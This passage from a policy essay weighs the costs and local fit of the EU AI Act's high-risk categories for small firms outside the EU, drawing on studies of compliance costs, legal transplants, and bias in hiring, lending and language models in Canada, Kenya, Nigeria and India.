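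Profits at the exposed technology companies began to fall in 2017, as they prepared, but the effect was no longer clear by 2019. One-off expenses rose but ordinary operating costs did not, so the companies seem to have paid mainly for setup. Deployers under the AI Act would also have to keep paying for human oversight.

Frey and Presidente also found that companies that relied more on digital products and services from the EU had lower profits, by about 2.2%, which they interpret as suppliers passing on their costs. A firm with no European customers, such as the Halifax agency, could pay for part of the AI Act in the same way if it bought a German CV tool.

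Johnson concludes that most, but not all, economic studies of the GDPR found some harm to firms. He also reports some privacy improvements, which do not appear in company accounts. These findings concern firms that the law affected directly or through suppliers. A firm that adopts rules voluntarily can choose the cheaper parts and stop if they cost too much.

### Delays, fines and promised savings

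*Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a survey of small technology companies that the App Association published in October 2025. The association is a trade group for app developers, and its funders include Apple. Nearly 60% of the European companies said that regulations had delayed their products, compared with 44% of the American ones. A third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply. The association's president used the results to call for a pause in Europe.

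The American figure is more surprising because the United States had no comparable federal AI law. If the two groups were otherwise alike, Europe's stricter rules would explain only the gap of about 16 percentage points. The survey question covered regulations in general, so even that gap may be due more to privacy law than to the AI Act, whose high-risk duties had not begun. The news report gives no sample size. The survey also covered companies that build software, while an agency that buys a CV tool has no product launch to delay.

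In a later ITIF paper, *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) argues that American companies will bear a disproportionate share of the costs because they supply so much of Europe's AI. She also objects to the Act basing fines on worldwide turnover. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, so the maximum fine of 7% would be nearly $20 billion, more than the $13 billion she gives as its yearly AI revenue. This is a reasonable complaint for a conglomerate, but it has little relevance to small deployers, and Nagrath does not estimate compliance costs.

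The Commission's recent figures are for savings. In its proposal for the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), it expected the changes to save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. Eunews (2025) reports that at least €225 million a year would come from extending simplifications for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), such as shorter technical documentation, to somewhat larger companies. If both figures are annual, more than half of the savings would go to companies that build AI and are too big to count as SMEs. Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* puts the upper limit for this group at just under 750 staff.

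The savings are also uncertain. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the Commission for relying mainly on internal analysis and doing no formal impact assessment. The Commission also estimated the savings for its own proposal, which differs from the final law. A small deployer in the EU gains mostly from the later deadline, which does not benefit a firm in Halifax because it had no deadline to meet.

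Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, consulted companies and civil society groups through 15 interviews and a workshop. Companies generally supported sorting AI by risk but found it hard to do in practice. They raised the cost of documentation and the heavier burden on smaller firms, and participants also discussed avoiding high-risk products altogether. Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma (2026), in *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors*, found the same worry about smaller firms in a review of 45 articles. Neither paper gives a cost figure for a small deployer, but both suggest that uncertainty adds to the cost.

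### Most tools carry few duties

The usual reply to these worries is that most firms will have little to do. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, writes that most AI applications will count as low-risk and face very few obligations, mostly about transparency. Only high-risk uses carry requirements that could seriously hinder a small firm.

This reply seems right for the typical small business, which uses AI to write text and analyse data, but it is a little weaker for firms with several tools. If one system in ten is high-risk, a firm with five tools picked at random would have a 41% chance of owning at least one high-risk tool. Small firms don't pick at random, and a bakery's five tools may all be harmless. A recruiter or a lender is much more likely to have a high-risk tool, because its main business is on the EU's list of high-risk uses.

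A firm also has to spend some time finding out that its tools are low-risk, which takes hours rather than weeks if the tools resemble the Commission's examples.

### What a firm abroad gets in return

An EU deployer that follows Article 26 avoids fines and can keep using its tool lawfully, but a Canadian firm that follows it for Canadian work gets neither benefit because it was never at risk. Most of the Act's help for small firms is also of little use to the Halifax agency.

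| Benefit | Is it open to the Halifax agency? |
|---|---|
| Priority in a regulatory sandbox, where a company tests AI under an authority's guidance | No. Priority requires a registered office or branch in the EU, although other small firms may apply |
| Lower fees for having a product assessed | Not tied to an EU office, but only providers pay these fees |
| Simplified technical documentation | Not tied to an EU office, but only for providers |
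| A lower ceiling on fines | Yes, for its Dublin work. Its Canadian work carries no EU fine |
| Official guidance and examples online | Yes, free of charge |
| Training and advice from national authorities | In practice, mainly for firms in that country |

The sandbox rule, in Article 62 of the Act, is the only relief in the table that expressly favours firms with a European address. The maximum fine for most companies is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, but for SMEs it is the lower of the two. If the agency had a turnover of €3 million, its maximum fine for breaking Article 26 on the Dublin job would be 3% of that, or €90,000, once the duty applies.

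The agency misses out on most of these reliefs because it is a deployer, and a recruitment agency in Cork would be in much the same position.

### The Halifax agency's costs

The table estimates what the agency would spend on its one high-risk tool, adapting the 2021 study's rate of €32 an hour, its times for comparable tasks and its allowance of €6,400 a year for a tenth of a specialist's time. The 15 hours for reading and sorting and the four hours for writing are assumptions. Canadian wages may differ, and the total leaves out lawyers' fees and the cost of any serious incident.

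| Task | Hours | Cost | In the cheap version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the rules, list the tools and give each a category | 15 | €480 | Yes |
| Write one page of rules | 4 | €128 | Yes |
| Brief all 22 staff for half an hour | 11 | €352 | Yes |
| Choose an overseer and define the job | 10 | €320 | No |
| Train the overseer | 8 | €256 | No |
| Set up monitoring and logs, with €500 of software | 9 | €788 | No |
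| Prepare notices for applicants | 9.1 | €291 | No |
| Oversee the tool for a year | A tenth of a post | €6,400 | No |
| **Total, full controls** | | **€9,015** | |
| **Total, cheap version** | | **€960** | |

Full controls would cost about €410 per employee in the first year. That is within a consultancy's estimate of €330 to €495 per employee for the GDPR, cited by Renda and colleagues, though the GDPR affects much more of a firm's work than one CV tool does.

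Oversight makes up 71% of the total, so the result depends heavily on how much oversight the agency needs. A tenth of a post is nearly four hours a week. If two hours of a recruiter's time were enough, the total would fall to about €5,900. It would fall further if recruiters already provide some of the required oversight when they check and sometimes overrule the list. An owner using the earlier decision rule should count only the extra hours as the cost of adopting now.

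A recruitment company a hundred times larger, with 2,200 staff and the same tool, would spread most of the paperwork over far more people.

| Cost per employee | 22 staff | 2,200 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Full controls, if oversight grows with the number of staff | €410 | €308 |
| Full controls, if the same few hours of oversight are enough | €410 | €20 |
| Cheap version | €44 | €16 |

Full controls would probably cost the larger company between €20 and €308, since a central team could check a sample of rankings from every office. The agency pays about €28 per employee for reading, sorting and writing alone, while the larger company pays about 28 cents. Being small is therefore a greater disadvantage in the paperwork than in the oversight that might catch a bad ranking.

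A trade association could remove much of that disadvantage by reading the rules once and giving its members a list of common tools and their categories. Renda and colleagues report that small-business representatives wanted shared platforms of this kind.

For a firm whose tools all fall under "everything else", the cheap version costs almost as much as fully adopting the Act's categories, because there are hardly any controls to add. For the Halifax agency, it costs only about a tenth as much. The agency would know that its CV tool was high-risk and would have a page of rules about it, but it would not have spent the €6,400 needed to pay someone to check the rankings.

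## Whether EU categories fit local risks

The time a firm spends on the EU's categories is worthwhile only if they help it find the tools that could harm people where it operates. The EU wrote Annex III with European societies, laws and courts in mind. A recruiter in Halifax, a mobile lender in Nairobi and a matchmaking service in Pune could each apply the list correctly and still monitor the wrong software.

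### How borrowed laws have fared

Watson (1974), in *Legal Transplants*, argued that societies take most of their law from other societies, so most law operates somewhere very different from the place it was made for. For example, Napoleon's armies imposed his civil code on much of Europe, but many countries kept it or a modified version after his defeat, and others copied it without being forced to. Graziadei (2006), in *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions*, attributes the code's success partly to its loose, adaptable wording. Importing countries often dropped parts of it, such as the articles on marriage and divorce.

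Countries that adopted the same legal wording did not always end up with the same law. French judges turned one article, on damage caused by things in a person's care, into a broad system of strict liability, but Italian and Dutch judges did not. Pierre Legrand, a critic of Watson, concludes that a rule gets its meaning from the culture around it, so another country can borrow only the words. That seems too strong because, as Graziadei replies, cultures are themselves mixtures of borrowings.

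Teubner (1998), in *Legal Irritants*, took a position between the two. An EU directive had just brought the continental principle of good faith into British consumer contracts, although British courts had called the idea "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". Teubner expected the principle to take on a new meaning in Britain and change the law around it, rather than be rejected or absorbed unchanged. In a small Canadian office, "high-risk" may likewise come to mean something useful, such as "ask the owner first", or something unhelpful, such as "the vendor has dealt with this".

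*Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) is the best-known attempt to measure how well borrowed law works. It covers 49 countries. Ten had developed their own formal legal systems, and 39 had received theirs from abroad. The paper classes 11 of the 39 as "receptive", because the country had adapted the foreign law or its people already knew the basic principles, and the other 28 as "unreceptive". It then compares how well the law worked in 1980–95, using an index of judicial efficiency, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks of broken contracts and expropriation.

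Unreceptive countries scored 0.7 standard deviations lower. Receptive countries scored about the same as those that had written their own law. These results control for OECD membership and for whether the law was originally English, French, German or Scandinavian. With a different index for 1997–98, the gap was larger, at 0.87 standard deviations.

Colombia copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly and made a few changes without understanding their effects. Japan spent years on comparative research and left room for local custom. Berkowitz and colleagues estimate that a receptive approach, like Japan's, would have raised Colombia's income per person in 1994 from $1,400 to about $3,785. That is a lot to infer from a comparison of 49 countries. The receptive group also combines countries that adapted foreign law carefully with countries such as Canada, where European settlers arrived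 in large numbers and brought their law with them. The study is therefore better evidence that badly received law works poorly than that adapting a law is enough to make it work.

### When a firm does the borrowing

A firm can adopt the AI Act's categories and controls, but unlike a parliament, it cannot create an authority to enforce them or rights for the people affected. Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, a job applicant in Cork will be able to complain to an authority that can inspect the ranking tool. An applicant in Halifax does not gain that right when a recruitment agency classifies its tool as high-risk.

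Firms have used legal labels before without adopting the legal structures they describe. In early twentieth-century China, many businesses called themselves limited liability companies but remained unincorporated family firms, according to research that Berkowitz and colleagues cite.

A category's meaning can also change before a firm sees the list. In *The European Union A.I. Act 2024*, a guide from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, Yadav (2025) writes that general-purpose models trained with very large amounts of computing power may be "high-risk". The Act instead puts such models in a separate class, for "systemic risk", and gives the duties to their makers. A shop owner who relied on the guide might apply full controls to a chatbot that drafts product descriptions because it runs on a large model.

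Contracts also carry law across borders. *Legal transplants through private contracting* treats the codes of conduct that multinationals impose on their suppliers as legal transplants. Toffel, Short and Ouellet (2013), in *Reinforcing Regulatory Regimes*, used 31,915 audits of 14,922 workplaces in 43 countries to see where suppliers followed their customers' labour codes.

Suppliers followed the codes most closely in countries that had ratified many labour treaties and had a free press. Strict domestic employment law made no clear difference by itself but strengthened the effect of the treaties, and international campaign groups strengthened the effect of a free press. Private codes therefore seem to work better alongside public institutions than as a replacement for them.

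These comparisons are between countries, so other differences between those countries could explain part of the result. The factories' customers also paid for audits, whereas a small deployer that adopts the EU's list voluntarily usually has no auditor. Still, the finding suggests that the list would do more good in Canada, where an applicant can take a discriminatory employer to a human rights commission, than in a country where nobody can challenge the employer's decision.

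### Canada: the right tools, but not every right question

The EU's list covers much of what concerns Canadian legislators about AI at work. The Senate's human rights committee studied the subject between February and May 2026. The Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* raises concerns about workplace surveillance, algorithmic discrimination and the lack of meaningful accountability. Annex III covers tools that monitor and evaluate workers and tools that rank applicants. The committee also worried that AI would reduce entry-level jobs for young people. No list of high-risk tools would address that harm, because a tool can treat every applicant fairly while still reducing the number of jobs available.

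Indigenous data governance fits the EU categories less well. In its 2026 interim report, the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology says that Indigenous Peoples have an inherent right to their own data, including cultural knowledge, and to decide how others use them. The committee calls this Indigenous data sovereignty and recommends that the government give it particular consideration. The EU's list classifies systems by their purpose and does not cover who should control the data.

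Suppose a Mi'kmaw community in Nova Scotia gives the Halifax agency its members' training records for a hiring programme. A recruiter pastes them into a general AI tool to draft a report to the programme's funder. Under the EU's scheme, this use falls under "everything else" because the tool evaluates nobody. The community could still object that the agency had sent its data to an outside company without asking. Privacy law might help individual members, but it does not obviously give the community as a whole a say.

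The same committee lists bilingualism among the values that Canadian AI should reflect. The Act correctly classes a CV tool as high-risk whether it reads English, French or both, but an agency in Moncton would not learn from that label to check whether the tool ranks a French CV below an English one with the same content. There appears to be no published field study of this in Canadian hiring, so it is a risk worth testing for rather than a known harm.

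Canadian human rights law applies to a tool whatever its EU category. The Canadian Human Rights Commission (2026) describes these laws as "quasi-constitutional", meaning that all other laws must be interpreted consistently with them. An employer that discriminates with a tool cannot defend itself by saying that the EU does not list the tool as high-risk. The commission wants the national AI strategy to go beyond compliance and advance accessibility and equality, according to *Canadian Human Rights Commission urges government to engage diverse communities* (So, 2026).

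The federal government sets its own impact levels using a questionnaire about each system rather than a list of uses. In a scenario by Etemad, software that sorts visa applications reaches level III, which requires peer review. The EU would probably also classify it as high-risk, under its migration category. Unlike a list, the questionnaire can give a high level to a use that nobody anticipated. But like the NIST framework, it would leave a small firm to judge the effects itself.

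Some of Annex III hardly matters to the agency, which doesn't run border posts, courts, police forces or power stations. A recruitment agency in Cork could ignore the same entries, so they are irrelevant because of the Canadian agency's type of business rather than its location.

### Kenya and Nigeria: the loan and what follows it

Credit scoring is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so a small lender in Nairobi or Lagos that uses AI to decide mobile loans would find its main tool on the list. This category fits Kenya and Nigeria well because people there borrow by phone. The list is less helpful with what happens after a loan is made.

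Regulators in both countries have punished lenders for how they collected debts. In August 2021 Nigeria's National Information Technology Development Agency fined Soko Lending 10 million naira after the company sent messages about borrowers' debts to people in their phone contacts. In September 2023 Kenya's data protection commissioner fined Mulla Pride, which ran two loan apps, nearly 3 million shillings. The company had used contact details from third parties to send threatening messages and make threatening calls.

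Annex III has no entry for debt collection, so a lender could oversee its credit-scoring tool carefully, put its automated reminders under "everything else", and still use them to shame a borrower in front of colleagues. However, neither regulator needed to show that AI was involved. These lenders misused personal data, and a simple script could have sent the messages. The cases show the limits of classifying only AI tools more than they show a gap in which AI tools the EU lists.

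Fraud detection is a clearer gap. The Act explicitly leaves it out of the credit-scoring entry, and Okoro and Radeljić list it, along with anti-money-laundering checks, among the tools that are not automatically high-risk just because a bank uses them. They warn that an unlisted system can still have serious consequences for consumers. A false alarm could freeze the account a trader uses to buy stock. But they give no count of customers wrongly blocked in Kenya or Nigeria. Until someone collects those figures, a lender there has good reason to record and review its false alarms, but not to assume that they do more harm than its credit score.

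A listed tool can also fail for a reason the list does not cover. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing (2026)* reports that evaluations in the Global South have documented models scoring populations absent from their training data, and bias that remained after developers removed the variables they suspected. The Act's full rules address part of this problem by requiring providers to consider where and in what setting people will use a high-risk system when they choose its data. A lender in Lagos that copied only the word "high-risk" would miss that protection, unless it asked the vendor which borrowers' repayment records the model was trained on.

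*The Global Majority in International AI Governance (2026)* collects broader criticism of exporting EU rules to developing countries, on the grounds that social norms, economies and enforcement capacity differ. Enforcement seems the most important for lending. Kenya and Nigeria already had data protection rules that these lenders broke, and fining them did more to identify the harm than Annex III could have.

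### India: the same uses, different groups

In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) asked whether Western ideas of fair AI work in India. The five researchers, all at Google, interviewed 36 academics, activists, lawyers and others, all of whom had worked with marginalised communities or on social justice for at least ten years. They also examined Indian AI projects, policies and news coverage.

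They found three kinds of problem. Data often misrepresent people, partly because half the population had no internet access at the time, so models fit middle-class men best. Developers treated Indians as test subjects for intrusive systems and gave them few ways to object. Government and the media were so hopeful about AI that organisations adopted it early for important decisions, with few journalists or researchers to examine it. The interviews explain how harm can happen but not how often, and none of the interviewees took part as a representative of small firms.

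Caste is the clearest example of what Western tests miss. The EU's list omits debt collection, but it has no such gap for caste because it names uses of AI, not groups of people. A hiring tool that ranks Dalits, the people whom the caste system treats as lowest, behind all other applicants is high-risk just as one that ranks women last is. The problem arises when the firm or its vendor tests the tool. A vendor that checks for race and gender bias could honestly tell a small employer in Chennai that it found no bias, even though nobody had checked for caste bias.

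Researchers found caste bias in several areas of Indian life before anyone used AI there, and more recently they have found it in AI models. These areas partly match the EU's list.

| Where studies found unequal treatment | EU category for an AI tool used there |
|---|---|
| Job applications and callbacks from call centres | High-risk |
| Decisions on farm loans | High-risk if the tool scores an individual borrower |
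| Matchmaking | Not on the high-risk list |
| Advice to workers on what pay to ask for | Not on the high-risk list |

*Sima AIunty (2026)* tested how language models judge possible marriage partners when caste and income vary. The models rated same-caste matches highest, and their ratings fell as the distance between castes grew. Dalit candidates received an additional penalty, which some families' preference for same-caste matches would not explain. A small matchmaking service that followed the EU's list would put such a tool under "everything else". Because the test used models directly, it does not show how many real services pass these judgments on to their customers.

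Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, looked at advice about money. They wrote 39,150 prompts in which an Indian technology worker, graduate or freelancer asks about a salary, a raise, a counter-offer or a price. Each prompt kept the person's qualifications and work the same and changed one detail, such as caste, religion, disability or home region. They put the prompts to nine models, in English and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and measured the gap between each pair of answers:

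*gap = difference between the two amounts ÷ their average × 100*

If a model suggests 900,000 rupees to one person and 1,100,000 to another with the same record, the gap is 200,000 divided by the midpoint of 1,000,000, or 20%. The average gap across all the comparisons was 20.2%, which is large enough to matter in a salary negotiation. But this average covers six kinds of personal detail, not just caste. It also measures the size of each difference without its direction, so it does not show which groups lose, and it would be above zero even if a model's answers varied at random.

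The EU would treat the same model differently depending on who used it. If an employer used it to decide workers' raises, it would probably be a high-risk system, but a worker asking a chatbot how large a raise to request falls outside Annex III's list of high-risk uses. The worker could still lose money if the chatbot suggests too little and the employer agrees to it.

### False comfort and wasted effort

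A firm that borrows the EU list, such as the Halifax agency, could neglect a harmful tool because the list leaves it out and also spend money controlling a harmless one because the list includes it.

| | High-risk in the EU | Not high-risk in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| **Could do real harm in Halifax** | The CV-ranking tool | A chatbot that tells applicants what salary to ask for |
| **Does almost no harm in Halifax** | A tool that decides which temporary worker to phone first, when recruiters will offer everyone a shift | The desk-booking assistant |

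Suppose the agency adds a careers chatbot to its website. Under the EU's categories, the agency would have to do little more than tell users that the chatbot is a machine. An owner who had sorted the firm's tools by Annex III might think that was enough. But if the chatbot suggested lower salaries to people who mentioned a foreign degree, 40 applicants a year might each accept $2,500 less than they could have got. Together they would lose $100,000 in their first year, and the agency might never notice. Nair and colleagues tested only Indian technology work, so their result doesn't show that the agency's chatbot does this, but it does give the agency a reason to try a few paired questions.

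The EU categories can also overstate a local risk. The agency uses a tool that scores its registered workers on skills and past jobs so that recruiters know whom to phone first. In the weeks before Christmas, it has more warehouse shifts than workers, so recruiters phone everyone the same morning and offer everyone work. The tool is still high-risk because it evaluates and profiles people, and it cannot use the exemption for minor tasks. At the rate used earlier for the CV tool, a year of oversight would cost €6,400, but in the busy weeks it would protect almost nobody. In January, when there are ten shifts for 60 people, the same ranking determines who gets paid. The owner could therefore save most of that money by concentrating the oversight in the slow months.

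The agency has a strong reason to notice and correct wasted effort because the effort is its own. False comfort harms applicants, who usually can't see how the tool treated anyone else. An owner who wants to protect applicants should therefore be quicker to add a local use to the list than to remove a European one.

### Why an imperfect list may still help

Annex III, the EU's list of high-risk AI uses, covers most of the ways a small firm could do serious harm with AI. It includes decisions about jobs, loans, schooling and urgent medical care, which matter in Halifax, Lagos and Chennai too. The older Indian research found caste discrimination in hiring and farm lending, and the list covers AI in both. Canada's AIDA would have put employment first among its classes. A firm that starts with Annex III would probably find its most dangerous tool sooner than one that starts without a list.

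The list also gives buyers and sellers common terms. If the agency asks a vendor in Berlin whether its CV tool is high-risk under Annex III, the vendor should already have the answer and the documents to support it. A question about a purely Canadian category might go unanswered or be expensive to answer. Watson's history supports this, since borrowed law has often been useful to people who had no part in writing it.

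Whether an imperfect list is better than none depends on what the firm would otherwise do. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* argues that methods for checking AI in the Global South already exist, but that nothing requires their use. A borrowed list is a weak substitute for a requirement, but it could prompt an owner to ask which tool needs checking. It would be worse than nothing if an owner who had been watching every tool out of caution stopped watching most of them because the list classed them as "everything else".

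Yadav criticises the Act's categories as too rigid. This is a reasonable criticism of a law, which takes years to change, but it applies less to a firm that uses the categories voluntarily, because the owner can add to them at any time.

### Keeping the method and changing the list

Most proposals for adapting foreign AI rules keep the steps of listing tools, judging their risk and controlling the riskiest ones, but change what counts as risky. Etemad describes a design in which countries share technical standards and measurement methods, and each adds its own rules. A proposal for schools in the Gulf states started from UNESCO's ethical assessment and added Arabic, Islamic educational values and the local curriculum. SCITUS similarly combines an American method with Canadian rules.

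The Halifax agency could do this on one page. It would keep Annex III and add four questions about each tool:

- Does it use data that an Indigenous community has a claim to control?
- Does it treat the same information differently in English and French?
- Could it affect someone's pay, housing or access to a service, even indirectly?
- Can the person affected find out and object?

A lender in Nairobi would want to replace the language question with separate questions about debt collection and frozen accounts. An employer in Chennai would ask the vendor for test results on caste and religion. Nair and colleagues have published their prompts and code, so a vendor could run such a test now, but a small employer would probably need help.

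Sambasivan and colleagues think changing the tests is not enough. They warn that making a model's outputs fair by local standards can be "window dressing" when the people affected have no influence over the data, the purpose or the complaints process. They want marginalised communities to take part in those decisions. That is a lot to ask of a firm with 22 staff, but the agency could show its four questions to a newcomers' association or a Mi'kmaw employment office before finalising them.

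Hardly any evidence yet shows whether adapted AI categories work better. Etemad's examples are hypothetical. Berkowitz and colleagues' cross-country results are encouraging, but they concern whole legal systems, most of them received from abroad in the nineteenth century. Even so, a trade association could afford to follow their advice to spend money on information and training before adopting a foreign law.

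Local corrections can also go wrong. Nair and colleagues mention earlier Indian work on CV screening and job assignment in which attempts to remove caste bias introduced new harms. A firm that adapts the list should therefore retest a tool after each correction.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether adding local questions to the EU's list makes it fit local risks better. They could give half of a group of recruitment agencies the EU's list and the other half the same list with local questions, and ask both to sort their tools. They would then test every tool themselves, using paired applications that differ in language, origin or caste. The better list would leave fewer harmful tools under "everything else" without putting many harmless ones under "high-risk".
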